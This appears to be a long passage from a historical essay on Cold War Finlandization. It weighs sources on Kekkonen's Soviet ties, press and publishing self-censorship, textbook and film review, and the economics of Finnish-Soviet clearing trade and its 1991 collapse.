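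The historians are not much more detached. Häikiö wrote the most thorough study of the law, but Karjalainen points out that Häikiö relied heavily on Junnila's book and that Häikiö's father had voted against the bill. Juhani Suomi, Kekkonen's biographer, had access to excellent sources but consistently interpreted Kekkonen's actions in the most favorable way and dismissed the law's opponents as hysterical. Hannu Rautkallio used material from former Soviet archives to argue that Kekkonen was a Soviet vassal. Both Suomi and Rautkallio had to infer Kekkonen's motives from the documents.

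Soviet memoirs also have problems. Vladimirov published his in 1993, and UpNorth's *“Fortuna” & The Finnish Style of Active Measures*, a polemical article on Soviet influence in Finland, repeats one of his stories while calling him an unreliable source. As a retired KGB officer, he had good reason to present himself as the Finns' reasonable friend, so the report that he would have accepted the National Coalition in 1979 needs confirmation from documents of the time. Yuri Deryabin, a Soviet diplomat who became Russia's first ambassador in Helsinki, wrote in 1997 that Finnish politicians, including Kekkonen, knew how Moscow sorted them into friends and enemies and exploited this without scruple. His account agrees with the Finnish evidence, but it also shifts blame from his former employers to the Finns.

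Paasikivi rewrote his diary notes towards the end of his life with publication in mind, so they show what he wanted posterity to know as well as what he thought at the time. This makes them less straightforward evidence than most diaries, which are usually more useful than memoirs because their authors do not know how things will turn out. They are still valuable because they reveal how bitterly the founder of the policy resented the Soviet Union. Kekkonen saw parts of the manuscript in the late 1950s and was horrified. He and Paasikivi's widow agreed that it was too early to publish, and the diaries came out only in 1985–86.

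The parliamentary record is exact and includes even the heckling, but it contains only what politicians were willing to say in public. Of the fifty-odd hours they spent on the Exceptional Law, 26 were in the constitutional committee, which kept no record of its discussions. The intelligence services' files would be the most useful, but Ritvanen could not use the Finnish security police archive for his study, and the archive of Russia's foreign intelligence service is closed.

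### Kekkonen or Moscow?

Holmila and Ahonen conclude that Finns, and Kekkonen above all, limited Finland's sovereignty and democracy more than the Soviet Union did. Kekkonen let Soviet officials into domestic politics, used them for his own benefit, and set an example that the rest of the elite followed.

Kekkonen's defenders answer that Soviet leaders trusted him personally and that Finland gained from it. They have some good evidence. His KGB channel reached the top of the Kremlin directly and fairly quickly. Deryabin recalled that the Soviet foreign ministry would prepare elaborate negotiating strategies and then find that the Finns had already settled the main points through the KGB. Soviet diplomats complained that KGB officers in Helsinki put Finnish interests ahead of Soviet ones. The diplomats were jealous of a rival service, but they are unlikely to have invented a Finnish advantage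 to flatter Kekkonen. The concessions he won in July 1970, and Soviet acceptance of the EEC agreement three years later, are also easier to explain if Brezhnev trusted him.

Kekkonen also cultivated ties with the West. The University of Helsinki's *British Intelligence influenced Finland's President Kekkonen through his English Teacher* traces his links with British and American intelligence back to the 1940s. Hämäläinen's research review, *Kekkosen Suomi lännen vaikuttamisoperaatioiden kohteena* (2023), recounts that when he became president, the British tried to set up an unofficial channel for feeding him selected information. Kekkonen looks more like a man who wanted every important contact to go through him than like the vassal Rautkallio describes.

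The defence is weakest in claiming that Kekkonen was irreplaceable. If Moscow demanded that he stay in office as a guarantee for the EEC agreement, it did so partly because he had spent seventeen years persuading both countries that nobody else would do. The claim was not tested until illness ended his presidency. Koivisto won the election of January 1982, and within a year he had the access to Moscow that supposedly belonged to Kekkonen. According to Koivisto's memoirs, the Soviet prime minister and Andropov had both advised him by the end of 1982 to keep in touch through the KGB, as Kekkonen had done. The two countries renewed the treaty in 1983.

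The practice cannot be blamed on Kekkonen alone, because it continued when he was no longer running the country. Before the same election, the chairman of the Centre Party talked with Soviet contacts about trade deals that would have improved the chances of his party's candidate. When this came to light years later, parliament's constitutional committee quickly rejected charges of treason. Holmila and Ahonen suspect that a prosecution would have embarrassed all the major parties, since each had sought some benefit from its own Soviet contacts.

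A president could keep a party out of office by hinting at Soviet anger only because Finns had good reason to fear it. Holmila and Ahonen are probably right that Kekkonen did more than Soviet officials to decide which Finns lost power and how long he stayed in office. But another ambitious politician could have done much the same in his place, as long as voters could not find out what Moscow would really do.

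## Evidence from newspapers, publishing and broadcasting

Journalists could have helped voters judge what politicians told them about Moscow. Finland had many newspapers, most in private or party hands, and in peacetime no official read them before they went to print. Yet by the 1970s the serious newspapers, the big publishers and the public broadcaster all treated the Soviet Union more gently than they treated other countries. Researchers broadly agree on this, but disagree about when the gentler treatment started, how far it went and why editors adopted it.

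### Laws on speech

The first limits came from the Allied Control Commission, which in 1945 made the Finnish government clear bookshops, cinemas and radio programmes of anything hostile to the Allies. According to FMQ, a Finnish music magazine, the national broadcaster, Yle, had to comply. Some wartime gramophone records were blatant propaganda, and the worst contained promises to turn large parts of the Soviet Union into a graveyard with German help.

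Arter's *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* describes the 1947 peace treaty as expressly forbidding anti-Soviet propaganda, though the relevant article concerned organisations, not newspapers. In April 1948, the month of the friendship treaty, Finland changed its criminal law so that anyone who published slander about a foreign state could go to prison for up to two years, if the president chose to press charges. The law stayed in force until 1995, according to the folklorist Tuija Saarinen's *The Soviet Union and Soviet Citizens in Finnish Magazines* (2014). Neither Saarinen nor Arter, in describing the law, names a journalist who went to prison under it. It may have deterred editors so effectively that no president needed to use it, or editors may rarely have thought about it.

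The president's discretion over prosecution probably mattered more than the two-year maximum sentence. Editors had to predict how Paasikivi or Kekkonen, rather than the Soviet Union, would react to an article, and the presidents were themselves guessing at the Soviet reaction. Caution compounds at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that Moscow would tolerate 100 critical articles a year, but a careful president signals a limit of 80. If editors leave the same margin for safety, they print 64, and if reporters do too, they submit only 51. Each group holds back only a fifth, but together they remove about half of the criticism Moscow would have tolerated.

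### Complaints, advertisers and a cartoon

Soviet diplomats relied on complaints day to day. *Cold War Finnish News Journalism* (Kortti 2022) recounts that the embassy's press department read the columns and editorials in Finnish papers, and that diplomats were quick to call the Finnish Foreign Ministry when something displeased them. *Mediacensuur in Finland tijdens de Koude Oorlog*, a Dutch student thesis on media censorship in Finland based on the ministry's archive and interviews with former correspondents and policymakers, reports that both the embassy and the Finnish government told journalists when they disliked an article, and that some critical journalists lost their jobs. The government also tried to influence foreign reporters working in Finland.

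Soviet leaders could also complain to the president. *Helsingin Sanomat*, the country's largest newspaper, ran critical articles about Eastern Europe after the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and Khrushchev complained to Kekkonen that Finnish writers were digging in the dustbins of history. Kekkonen watched the coverage closely anyway. He wrote so many sharp private letters to editors and others who had annoyed him that Finns had a name for them, "mill letters".

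In one of the better-documented interventions, a Finnish minister tried to stop a cartoon from being displayed in New York. Kari Suomalainen, the cartoonist of *Helsingin Sanomat*, had entered it in an international contest in London in 1958. It parodied Ilya Repin's painting of men hauling a barge along the Volga, with the countries of Eastern Europe as the haulers and Khrushchev shouting at the Western leaders that they should be ashamed of their imperialism. An enlargement was to hang opposite the United Nations building. Johannes Virolainen, the foreign minister in Fagerholm's short-lived coalition, was in New York at the time. He wrote to Fagerholm asking him to get the newspaper's owner to keep the cartoon away, arguing that the freedom of the press was precious but the freedom of the country more so. Virolainen was worried about the location, because Soviet diplomats would have found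 the cartoon harder to ignore across the street from their own delegation than in a Helsinki newspaper.

Companies also put pressure on newspapers. In the early 1970s some firms that profited from Soviet trade, among them the tights manufacturer Hyvon Kudeneule, refused to advertise in *Uusi Suomi*, the newspaper of the conservative National Coalition, because they did not want to risk their Soviet orders. The paper lost advertising income whether or not Soviet officials ever looked at the advertisements.

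### Passive and active self-censorship

Esko Salminen's *Vaikeneva valtiomahti?* (1996) is the fullest study of how Finlandization affected journalists. It covers the press and other media from 1968 to 1991 and names individuals. Salminen looked closely at how Finnish papers reported the exile of the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and events in the Baltic republics, especially Estonia.

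Arter summarises Salminen's distinction between passive and active self-censorship. Self-censorship is passive when a journalist avoids criticising the Soviet bloc out of real concern for Finland's position, fearing Soviet reprisals or even intervention. Active self-censorship is a deliberate tactic that a journalist or politician uses because it is politically useful. Ben Zyskowicz, a National Coalition member of parliament since 1979, described the passive kind when he said that "it was necessary to deny the truth". The diplomat and journalist Max Jakobson had the active kind in mind when he argued that the danger to Finland in the 1970s came from submission inside the country. The historian Jukka Nevakivi thought that active self-censorship had produced a "decaying elite culture", and that this was the only distinctively Finnish thing about Finlandization.

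Some editors gave another reason, which fits neither category well. According to *The Silent Estate?*, English Phrasings' review of Salminen's book, Salminen found that many editors and journalists censored themselves to preserve press freedom. The review describes state radio and television as fairly easy for the Soviet authorities to influence, whereas the newspapers were too varied and too used to independence. An editor might reasonably think that if papers voluntarily avoided a few subjects, neither the embassy nor the government would have much of a case for formal control. Finnish newspapers did come through the Cold War without a censorship office. But the subject they gave up was the one on which Finnish readers most needed an independent press, and an editor who had merely been timid would have had a strong motive to claim afterwards that he had been protecting press freedom.

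An article's absence doesn't show whether editors held back because they feared for the country or because they benefited from doing so, but the timing helps somewhat to distinguish the two. If they mainly feared for the country, they should have been most careful in the late 1940s, when it was in most danger, rather than around 1970, when Kekkonen's goodwill was most valuable to them.

### The outspoken 1950s

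Kortti argues that Finnish media were more Americanised than Finlandized before the late 1960s. He was responding to a 2021 Yle documentary series that, in his view, presented the whole Finnish elite as Finlandized throughout the Cold War.

His main example is *Helsingin Sanomat* under Eljas Erkko, who had gone to school in Brooklyn while his father was in exile from Tsarist Finland. As foreign minister in 1939, Erkko took such a hard line in negotiations with Stalin that Paasikivi later called the Winter War "Erkko's war". After 1945 he ran the paper and its parent company as a committed friend of the United States. The company published the Finnish edition of *Reader's Digest*, which carried enough anti-communist material to amaze his American colleagues. He told them that he wanted to touch the danger line without going over it, and that where to stop was "a matter of instinct more than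 of brains".

All the major non-communist newspapers ran articles and photographs from the United States Information Service, though this material usually avoided direct criticism of the Soviet Union. *Helsingin Sanomat* also bought copy from the Information Research Department, a propaganda section of the British Foreign Office. The evening paper *Ilta-Sanomat* was a regular customer of a London news agency that the CIA had founded, until the connection became public in 1975. The Finnish press's boldness therefore came partly from abroad, and Finnish readers got their more critical news of the Soviet Union from sources with their own interest in what Finns believed.

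According to Kortti, the press began to control what it published after the Soviet note of 1961, and real deference to Soviet interests started only in the late 1960s. His evidence comes mostly from one unusually pro-American newspaper, and smaller papers with weaker owners may have given in sooner. But if his dates are roughly right, Finnish editors criticized the Soviet Union more freely just after Soviet troops left Porkkala than when Helsinki was preparing to host the European security conference, which fear of invasion does not explain well.

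Finnish coverage of the Soviet Union may have been gentle because of calculation or experience. The crises of 1958 and 1961 had taught Finns that the Soviet leadership could make trouble without sending an army, so an editor in 1970 may have had a more realistic fear than an editor in 1955. After the Vietnam War, many young Finns, including young journalists, also thought worse of the United States and better of the Soviet Union, and some of the gentle coverage reflected what its writers believed.

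### Counting friendly and hostile mentions

In *Illusions of Friendship?*, Luostarinen and Suikkanen (2004) measured the tone of newspapers from across the political spectrum between 1945 and the end of the century. They coded each mention of certain countries and organisations as positive if the context was alliance, friendship or cooperation, and as negative if it was distance, restriction or an enemy image. Some mentions were both positive and negative.

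| Subject | Share of all mentions | Positive | Negative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union or Russia | 37.5% | 77.5% | 8.1% | 14.4% |
| Western Europe, including the EC and EU | 12.6% | 54.1% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| Nordic cooperation | 11.2% | Nearly all | Very few | Very few |
| United Nations | 9.0% | Nearly all | Very few | Very few |
| United States | 5.3% | 54.8% | 45.2% | None |

The Soviet Union and Russia were mentioned 222 times, and by these percentages only 18 of the mentions were hostile. The American figures rest on only about 31 mentions, 14 of them hostile. Even with so few mentions, the gap between 8 and 45 per cent is too wide to be due to chance. The gap would be wider without the later years, because in 1995, when the Soviet Union had gone and Finland was in the European Union, 30 per cent of the mentions of the Soviet Union and Russia were negative. The changes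 over time also fit Kortti's dates. Mentions that combined favourable and unfavourable comments made up 27 per cent of the total in 1945 and 22 per cent in 1948, well above the average for the whole period.

In 1968, the year of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the newspapers in the sample hardly mentioned the Soviet Union. Luostarinen and Suikkanen guess that editors had nothing good to write and did not dare to write anything bad. This is plausible, but their sample emphasised national celebration days. A newspaper could have condemned the invasion in August and not mentioned it on Independence Day in December, and the sample would mostly have missed the criticism.

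The choice of days affects the friendly mentions too. A leading article for a national holiday was the natural place for a sentence about good relations with the Soviet Union, and papers gave up nothing by printing one. The Barents Observer's *Talk about friendship between Finland and the Soviet Union was liturgy* reports that Yuri Deryabin, the former Soviet diplomat, later called all the talk of friendship "liturgy", and that most Finns had regarded it that way since the war. If so, the 77.5 per cent figure measures how often the papers repeated a ritual statement. Finding out whether their readers could learn about Soviet labour camps or the war in Afghanistan would require news pages from ordinary weekdays.

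### Solzhenitsyn's publishers

The Helsinki publisher Tammi accepted some of Solzhenitsyn's books and refused another. In 1963 it issued *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, his short novel about a prisoner in one of Stalin's camps. This took no courage, because a Moscow magazine had printed the novel the year before with Khrushchev's personal approval. Tammi later published more of Solzhenitsyn's work, much of it in the Keltainen kirjasto ("Yellow Library"), its prestigious series of modern classics.

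Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* came out in Paris in 1973. It uses the testimony of former prisoners to tell the history of the whole Soviet camp system, and argues that terror was the foundation of the Soviet state, not just Stalin's perversion of it. The Soviet government expelled Solzhenitsyn in February 1974. The Finnish publisher Tammi did not take the book, in what the Finnish film historian Alanen (2012) calls an atmosphere of political caution. The other Finnish publishers also felt unable to take it, according to *Solzhenitsyn and Silberfeldt*, published by Books from Finland.

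Finns could still read Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* in Finnish. Esa Adrian translated the three volumes, which appeared in 1974, 1976 and 1978. The Swedish house Wahlström & Widstrand shared the publication with Kustannuspiste, a firm in the Finnish city of Tampere, and the first volume was printed in Sweden. Finnish shops sold the book, and the first volume was available within about a year of the Paris edition.

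The loss to Finns was therefore fairly specific, in that the country's leading publishers did not put their names on the book. The Swedish imprint also let everyone treat it as a foreign product for which Finland bore no responsibility, which suited the Finnish government and perhaps the Soviet embassy too.

Tammi may have been more careful than it had to be. The translation caused no crisis in Finnish-Soviet relations, even after a firm in Tampere had helped publish it, which suggests that the Soviet Union would tolerate a Finnish edition of some kind. But Soviet officials may have overlooked a small firm when they would have protested about Tammi, just as Virolainen thought the cartoon harmless in one place and dangerous in another. It is also unclear from the refusal whether Tammi feared for the country, for its own business or for its standing with Kekkonen.

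Paasikivi's diaries had a similar history, but with a much longer delay. Attempts to stop their publication in 1985 failed. By then Paasikivi had been dead for almost thirty years and Kekkonen had left office, so the main thing left to protect was the official story of a friendship, which Paasikivi's private bitterness contradicted.

### Film, radio and television

Films were easier to stop than books because a state board had to approve them before cinemas could show them, while publishers could print without prior approval and face any consequences afterwards. The law allowed the board to reject films that might harm Finland's relations with other countries. In the 1970s the board banned the Finnish-born director Caspar Wrede's 1970 film of *Ivan Denisovich*, although the novel was freely on sale. As late as 1986 it banned *Born American*, a violent adventure film by the Finnish director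 Renny Harlin about young Americans who stray across the Soviet border.

The novel and the film were treated differently less because of their content than because the film needed official approval. The Soviet embassy could hold the Finnish government answerable for approving a film, whereas no official had approved Tammi's novels. A government that wants to avoid offence has reason to be strictest where its own permission is required, and editors and producers in those fields cannot publish first and defend the decision afterwards.

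Yle, the public broadcaster, was even more exposed. Raimo Salokangas, in a chapter of Bastiansen and Werenskjold's *The Nordic Media and the Cold War*, discusses self-censorship at Yle in connection with the national interest. People at a public broadcaster could see caution about the Soviet Union as part of their job, as a diplomat would. Yle's Moscow correspondents were usually communists, according to Kortti. The British government did not trust Yle to give Finns reliable information. The BBC closed its services for the other Nordic countries in 1957 but kept broadcasting in Finnish until 1997.

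Yle was the only broadcaster that belonged to both the western European broadcasting union and its socialist counterpart. Finnish television carried American-style advertising and was the first in Europe to finance programmes through sponsorship. *Cold War Television Diplomacy* (Saarenmaa and Cronqvist, 2020), a study of how Yle presented East Germany between 1970 and 1989, describes the Finns as "hardly passive objects" of foreign pressure. A Finnish family in 1975 could watch cautious news about the Soviet Union and then an evening of American entertainment, and the news probably did little to make them feel part of the East.

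### School history

Schoolbooks also had to pass a state review, a practice that began under Russian rule in the late nineteenth century and lasted until 1989. Sirkka Ahonen traces its effects on history teaching in a chapter of Aunesluoma and Kettunen's *The Cold War and the Politics of History* (2008). She was one of the textbook authors whom critics accused of Finlandization, so she is well informed but not neutral.

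In 1945, on the orders of the Control Commission, the Finnish authorities banned nine history textbooks and toned down the language of others. Textbook authors stopped calling the October Revolution a calamity and dropped a comparison of Soviet policy in 1940–41 with the deeds of Genghis Khan. Ahonen considers the changes largely cosmetic. Through the 1950s a widely used textbook still presented the Continuation War as pure Russian aggression. She concludes that the treaty of 1948 did not in itself lead to self-censorship, which agrees with Kortti's findings on the press.

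Finnish textbooks changed in the 1970s, when a school reform brought in a new generation of books. Larry Shaw, an American educationist, compared how these books treated the United States and the Soviet Union. In a Finnish journal in 1981, he accused their writers of adopting the Soviet view of history to avoid giving offence. A member of parliament took up the matter within weeks. Janne Holmén compared Norwegian, Swedish and Finnish textbooks for a study published in 2006 and concluded that Shaw had been right.

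Ahonen's reply is only partly convincing. She and a fellow author had argued at the time that they took their information from each superpower's own publications, and that their textbooks criticised the United States and praised the Soviet Union because those publications did. As Holmén pointed out, historians are supposed to allow for such bias in their sources. Ahonen is more convincing when she replies that Holmén relied heavily on reviews commissioned by the National Board of Education without asking about the reviewers' politics, and that some textbook authors were mainly trying to counter an old Finnish hatred of Russians.

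Ahonen's own comparison of two textbooks is more damaging than her defence. Her team included an active Social Democrat, and the other included an active member of the conservative National Coalition. Both books praised Soviet technology and dwelt on racial conflict in the United States. Ahonen's book left out the problems of the collective farms, Soviet citizens' lack of civil rights and the trouble in the satellite states. The other book was even more enthusiastic about the Soviet economy, although it condemned Stalin's persecution of his opponents. If the teams had written from conviction, their books would probably have differed much more. Ahonen attributes the similarity to self-censorship and the state review. Publishers also had a financial motive, because those that accepted the Board's suggestions without argument got their books to market faster than their competitors.

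Finns could be quite firm when faced with a definite proposal. In 1973 Finland and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission on schoolbooks, and two years later its Soviet members suggested that Finnish textbooks stop mentioning the secret protocol of 1939, in which Stalin and Hitler had divided up eastern Europe. Soviet historians denied that the protocol existed. The Finnish members refused, with the Board's support, and produced archival evidence of the protocol. At about the same time, the municipality of Pirkkala was testing a draft history course, basically a translated Soviet textbook, under the auspices of the Board and the University of Tampere. The press reported on the course, 37 members of parliament put a question to the government, and the project ended.

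Finnish officials refused an explicit Soviet request to delete a fact, while Finnish authors left out other facts without, as far as anyone has shown, any Soviet official asking them to. People who receive an explicit request can discuss it, look for evidence, count on support and refuse. An author who skips a paragraph on civil rights because the reviewers might not like it has no request to refuse, and may make the decision in a few seconds.

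### What *Hymy* could print

While serious newspapers worded their coverage carefully, the scandal magazine *Hymy* ("Smile"), the most popular magazine in Finland, published stories about Soviet black marketeers, spies, prostitutes and defectors. It sold 435,000 copies in 1970, in a country of about 4.5 million people. Saarinen cites an estimate of six readers per copy, which would mean 2.6 million readers. She also gives a lower sales figure of 350,000, which is still nearly five times that of the respectable weekly *Suomen Kuvalehti*.

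Saarinen examined every article on the Soviet Union and its citizens that the magazine published between 1972 and 1991. She found 224, or about eleven a year, more than on any other foreign country. Professional journalists wrote them, but the stories largely came from readers. By then hundreds of thousands of Finns were visiting the Soviet Union and bringing stories home. In a typical article, an honest Finn married a Soviet woman and then found that she had only wanted an exit permit. Other articles were about Soviet partisans who murdered Finnish civilians during the war.

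*Hymy* criticized Finland as well. In 1973 it printed a photograph of armed Finns crossing the border to blow up Soviet roads and locks, and blamed Finland for starting the Continuation War. In 1979 it showed pictures of dead Soviet prisoners in Finnish camps. Both subjects were unwelcome to patriotic readers, but the 1973 piece was close to what Kekkonen was saying about the war in his speeches of those years.

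The magazine got away with all this because it was not respectable. Neither the Finnish government nor the Soviet embassy treated a story about a swindling bride as a statement about foreign policy. *Political Nonconformity in Finnish Men's Magazines during the Cold War* (Saarenmaa, 2015) discusses nonconformity in another branch of the disreputable press. Soviet tolerance evidently depended on who was speaking as much as on what they said.

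*Hymy* is strong evidence that Finns knew bad things about the Soviet Union and had some way to talk about them. It is much weaker evidence that *Helsingin Sanomat* could have printed whatever it liked. Saarinen writes that people could express anti-Soviet feelings in the magazine without any censorship, but also that its publishers had to keep the official line in mind. Its stories dealt mostly with private lives. Readers could learn from them to distrust Soviet brides, but would have learned very little about whether Finland really had to give up Nordek. Finns lacked open argument, in places that politicians had to take seriously, about what the Soviet government was doing and what Finland should do about it.

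### Editors' reasons and Soviet limits

Lounasmeri (2013), in *Through Rose or Blue and White Glasses?*, studied how different papers managed to report critically on the Soviet Union and why they chose their approaches. She combined newspaper texts on major events of the last Soviet decades with interviews with people who had been editors-in-chief at the time. Editors can explain what their papers left out and what worried them, which the printed texts alone do not show.

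Editors' recollections are unreliable in the same ways as politicians'. After 1991, an editor could explain a past silence as prudence, as a tactic to protect the paper, or as something the owner had insisted on. He may also not have known why he had kept silent. If Erkko judged by instinct what was too dangerous to print, he could hardly have explained his reasons thirty years later.

Lounasmeri also notes that critics have often found Finnish public discussion too consensual, and that Finnish political journalists were careful about home affairs and economic policy too. Soviet diplomats were not going to protest about an article on interest rates, so some of the caution in foreign reporting may have been the ordinary manner of a small country in which editors, ministers and company directors all knew one another. Luostarinen and Suikkanen's figures limit how much this can explain, because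 they show that the same newspapers readily criticized the United States.

*Dominoes Rising*, Perendi's study of a large body of Finnish press coverage, contrasts newspapers' support for the Baltic republics' struggle for independence towards the end of the Cold War with an indifferent official policy. Salminen had stressed how little the papers reported from Estonia, but his period began in 1968, and a newspaper could have ignored Estonia in 1975 and supported its independence in 1990. By then Gorbachev had loosened censorship at home, and Soviet citizens had been able to read *The Gulag Archipelago* since 1989. Finnish editors took fewer risks by speaking up, so their new frankness does not show what they could safely have published under Brezhnev.

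The useful evidence of how much the Soviet Union would tolerate comes from cases where someone published despite the risk of a Soviet reaction, as *Helsingin Sanomat* did after 1956 and the Finnish publisher of *The Gulag Archipelago* did in the 1970s. These cases show that it would tolerate more than most editors allowed themselves to publish, at least for a single book or newspaper. They do not show what would have happened if every editor had acted as Erkko did at *Helsingin Sanomat* at the same time. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's archive can show which articles Soviet diplomats complained about, but a complaint proves only that an article annoyed them. Finnish officials usually tried to settle the matter before anyone could find out what the Soviet Union would do next.

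## Evidence from institutions, trade and public opinion

Finland kept its democratic institutions even though its editors and party leaders held back so much. Singleton counted 32 governments between November 1944 and early 1981, of which 19 were coalitions of the centre and the left. Parliament still had the single chamber and proportional voting introduced in 1906, and parties gained and lost seats at elections. The Communists' alliance, the SKDL, won 49 seats in 1945 but only 35 in 1979, while no ruling Communist party in Eastern Europe risked such a loss at the polls. Elections decided less in Finland than in most of Western Europe, because some parties stayed out of government whatever their results, and in 1973 parliament extended Kekkonen's presidency without an election.

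Private owners held most of the economy, and state companies produced at most about a fifth of industrial output. Foreigners could not freely buy Finnish firms until 1993, but this had little to do with Moscow. Paavonen (2015) explains in *From national protection to global market economy* that the restrictions dated from before the war, and that Finland had been unusually protectionist since the early years of its independence.

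The army remained a conscript force whose officers planned to resist an attack from any direction, including the east. In November 1978, four months after Finland had turned down joint exercises with the Soviet Union, Kekkonen publicly disputed reports that the Soviet defence minister had proposed them. Finland 100 records that the reports were accurate. Kekkonen's denial obscured a successful refusal that could have taught Finns something about what the Soviet Union would tolerate.

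Finland also built a Nordic welfare state, usually a little later than its neighbours. Hjerppe's *An Economic History of Finland* dates child allowances and maternity leave to the 1940s, pensions for the whole population to the 1950s and the public health-care system to 1970. By the 1980s Finnish incomes were among the most evenly distributed in the world.

### Growth

Hjerppe puts Finland's economic growth at 4.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, or 4.3 per cent per person, which multiplied average income by about 2.6. The World Economic Forum (2019) reports that Finnish incomes were once almost 30 per cent below Sweden's and that the gap shrank to less than 10 per cent during the 1970s and 1980s, but Hjerppe writes that Finland caught up with Sweden at the end of the 1980s. In a 2011 doctoral dissertation, Kokkinen calls Finland one of the few poor countries to catch up in this way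 in the twentieth century.

These figures rule out the idea that deference to Moscow impoverished Finland, but they are much weaker evidence that it made Finland rich. Income per person had also grown by 3.8 per cent a year between 1920 and 1938, when Finns regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy and hardly traded with it. Many other European countries, both inside and outside NATO, matched Finland's pace after 1950. Hjerppe attributes Finland's growth mainly to high investment and, from the 1960s, to rising productivity.

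Singleton thought neutrality must have helped, because it kept military spending low and let Finns trade everywhere, but he admitted that nobody could measure how much. Restraint also had economic costs. Finland turned down Marshall aid because of the international situation, and joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of Western market economies, only in 1969.

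### Trade with the East and the West

Finland traded with its two sets of partners under different rules. In the West its firms competed for customers who paid in convertible currency, and tariffs on industrial goods came down in stages. Finland and the EFTA countries had abolished almost all such tariffs between them by the end of 1967, and the last duties between Finland and the European Community ended in 1984 and 1985. Forest products fell from 75 per cent of Finnish exports in 1960 to 34 per cent in 1995 as firms in other industries learned to sell abroad.

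Finland's trade with the Soviet Union resembled barter. The two governments agreed on a framework every five years and a list of goods every year. A Finnish company that imported Soviet oil paid the Bank of Finland in Finnish marks, and a shipyard that sold an icebreaker to the Soviet Union collected its marks from the same bank. The two sides kept the account in "clearing roubles", which could not be spent elsewhere. The account had to balance over time, so Finland could sell the Soviet Union only about as much as it bought.

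Finland bought mainly oil from the Soviet Union. When oil prices jumped in 1973, Finland's bill rose, and the Soviet Union had to take more Finnish goods in exchange. Hjerppe credits this with sparing Finland the lasting high unemployment of Western Europe. By 1981 energy made up 87 per cent of Finland's imports from the Soviet Union, and after the second oil crisis about four-fifths of Finland's shoe exports went there. Hemmilä and Koponen, in *Fluctuations in trade between Finland and the Soviet Union*, contrast these planned sales with exports to the West, which swung sharply with demand for wood and paper.

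Paavonen puts the Soviet Union's average share of Finnish trade between 1945 and 1990 at 16 per cent. The share varied widely over that period, and Country Studies' *Finland Foreign Trade* describes two cycles, the first driven by reparations and the second by oil.

| Period | Soviet share of Finnish trade | Western share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1930s | Almost nil | Britain alone took about 45% of exports over the decade |
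| Late 1940s | Rose above 30%, with reparations | Recovering |
| 1950s | Falling; about 30% with the whole Soviet bloc in 1958 | Growing |
| 1960s | Still falling | Growing |
| 1970s | Rising after 1973 | About three-fifths with Western Europe, the long-run norm |
| Early 1980s | About 25% at the peak | In 1980, EFTA and the EEC supplied 51% of imports and took 64% of exports |
| 1986 | About 18% | About 61% with Western Europe |

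Even at its peak, the Soviet share of Finland's trade was about a quarter, roughly half that of Western Europe. That was still a large share to depend on one country for. Yuri Deryabin, the former Soviet diplomat, recalled Kekkonen remarking in 1977 that Paasikivi must be turning in his grave, since he had thought Finland's sovereignty might be in danger if the share rose above 25 per cent. Kekkonen added that Paasikivi had been a pessimist.

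Sutela (2005), in *Finnish trade with the USSR*, examines why East Europeans generally saw trade with the Soviet Union as a burden while Finns saw it as a blessing. Paavonen's explanation is mostly about prices. Finland paid roughly the publicly known world price for oil, whereas Soviet buyers often paid more than world market prices for Finnish ships and machines. At least once in the 1970s, the Soviet side suggested switching to convertible currency but dropped the idea when the Finns objected. The Soviet Union was apparently willing to pay something for a friendly neighbour. Lavikainen (2018), in *The Determinants of Finnish Export Structure, 1956–1989*, found signs that Soviet orders helped Finnish industry raise its technical level, but also that labour-intensive firms used them to avoid competition after tariffs were removed.

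### The Soviet reactors

Finland's government put politics ahead of the buyer's preference when it chose a supplier for the country's first commercial nuclear power plant. The power company, IVO, wanted a reactor from AEG in West Germany or Westinghouse in the United States. According to Holmila and Ahonen, the government overruled the company in 1969 and ordered from the Soviet Union as part of a wider trade deal that covered two reactors. Finnish engineers then added their own safety and automation technology.

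The order was political, but Finland also had a commercial reason to place it. Under the clearing system, Finland had to find Soviet goods worth buying if it wanted to sell more ships, and a nuclear plant was a large purchase. Finland had bought its research reactor from the United States, and it ordered its next two power reactors from the Swedish company ASEA. Finnair, which the state also owned, never bought Soviet aircraft. The net cost of the deal is the difference between what IVO got and what it would have got from AEG or Westinghouse, minus the profit on the extra exports. Trade statistics don't include either figure.

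### The collapse of 1991

In December 1990 the Soviet Union withdrew from a five-year trade agreement it had signed fourteen months earlier. Finnish exports to the Soviet Union fell by 67 per cent in two quarters, from 2.4 to 0.8 per cent of Finland's GDP. Finland was already entering a depression in which output fell by about 12 per cent and unemployment reached 18 per cent. The Soviet decision had nothing to do with Finnish conduct, so it comes close to a natural experiment on how much Finland depended on Soviet trade.

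Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen (2021), in *Can large trade shocks cause crises?* (summarised in VoxEU's *Large trade shocks and economic crises*), estimated the effect of losing Soviet trade with a statistical model in which foreign events affect the Finnish economy but Finland is too small to affect the world economy. The loss cut GDP by about 1.5 per cent at once and by 4.7 to 5.9 per cent by the middle of 1993. GDP was then 17.4 per cent below its trend, so the Soviet collapse accounts for between 27 and 34 per cent of the shortfall. Shocks from inside Finland, above all the end of a credit boom, account for about 43 per cent. Other economists had considered the trade collapse the main cause. The smaller estimate looks more convincing, because the Finnish stock market had crashed more than a year before the Soviet withdrawal, and because Sutela (2006), in *Finnish Trade with the USSR*, reports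 that in official models at the time lost exports also accounted for only 2 to 3 percentage points of the fall in 1991.

Each mark of lost exports cost the economy about three marks. That ratio gives a rough idea of the damage Soviet economic punishment might have done earlier. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union took about a quarter of Finnish exports, and exports were worth at least a fifth of GDP, so exports to the Soviet Union were perhaps 5 per cent of GDP. Losing two-thirds of them would, at the same ratio, have cost Finland about 10 per cent of its output. The ratio may be too high for a healthier economy than Finland's in 1991, and the Soviet Union would also have hurt itself. Still, a Finnish minister in 1982 had reason to fear Soviet displeasure even if he thought an invasion impossible.

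### Did ordinary Finns defer as well?

The diplomat Max Jakobson often argued that Finlandization affected the elite and that ordinary people were fairly immune to it. In his view, the pro-Soviet faction looked bigger than it was because it was loud and knew it had Soviet support. Jakobson belonged to the elite himself but had a grievance, because Soviet opposition had blocked his candidacy for UN secretary-general in the early 1970s.

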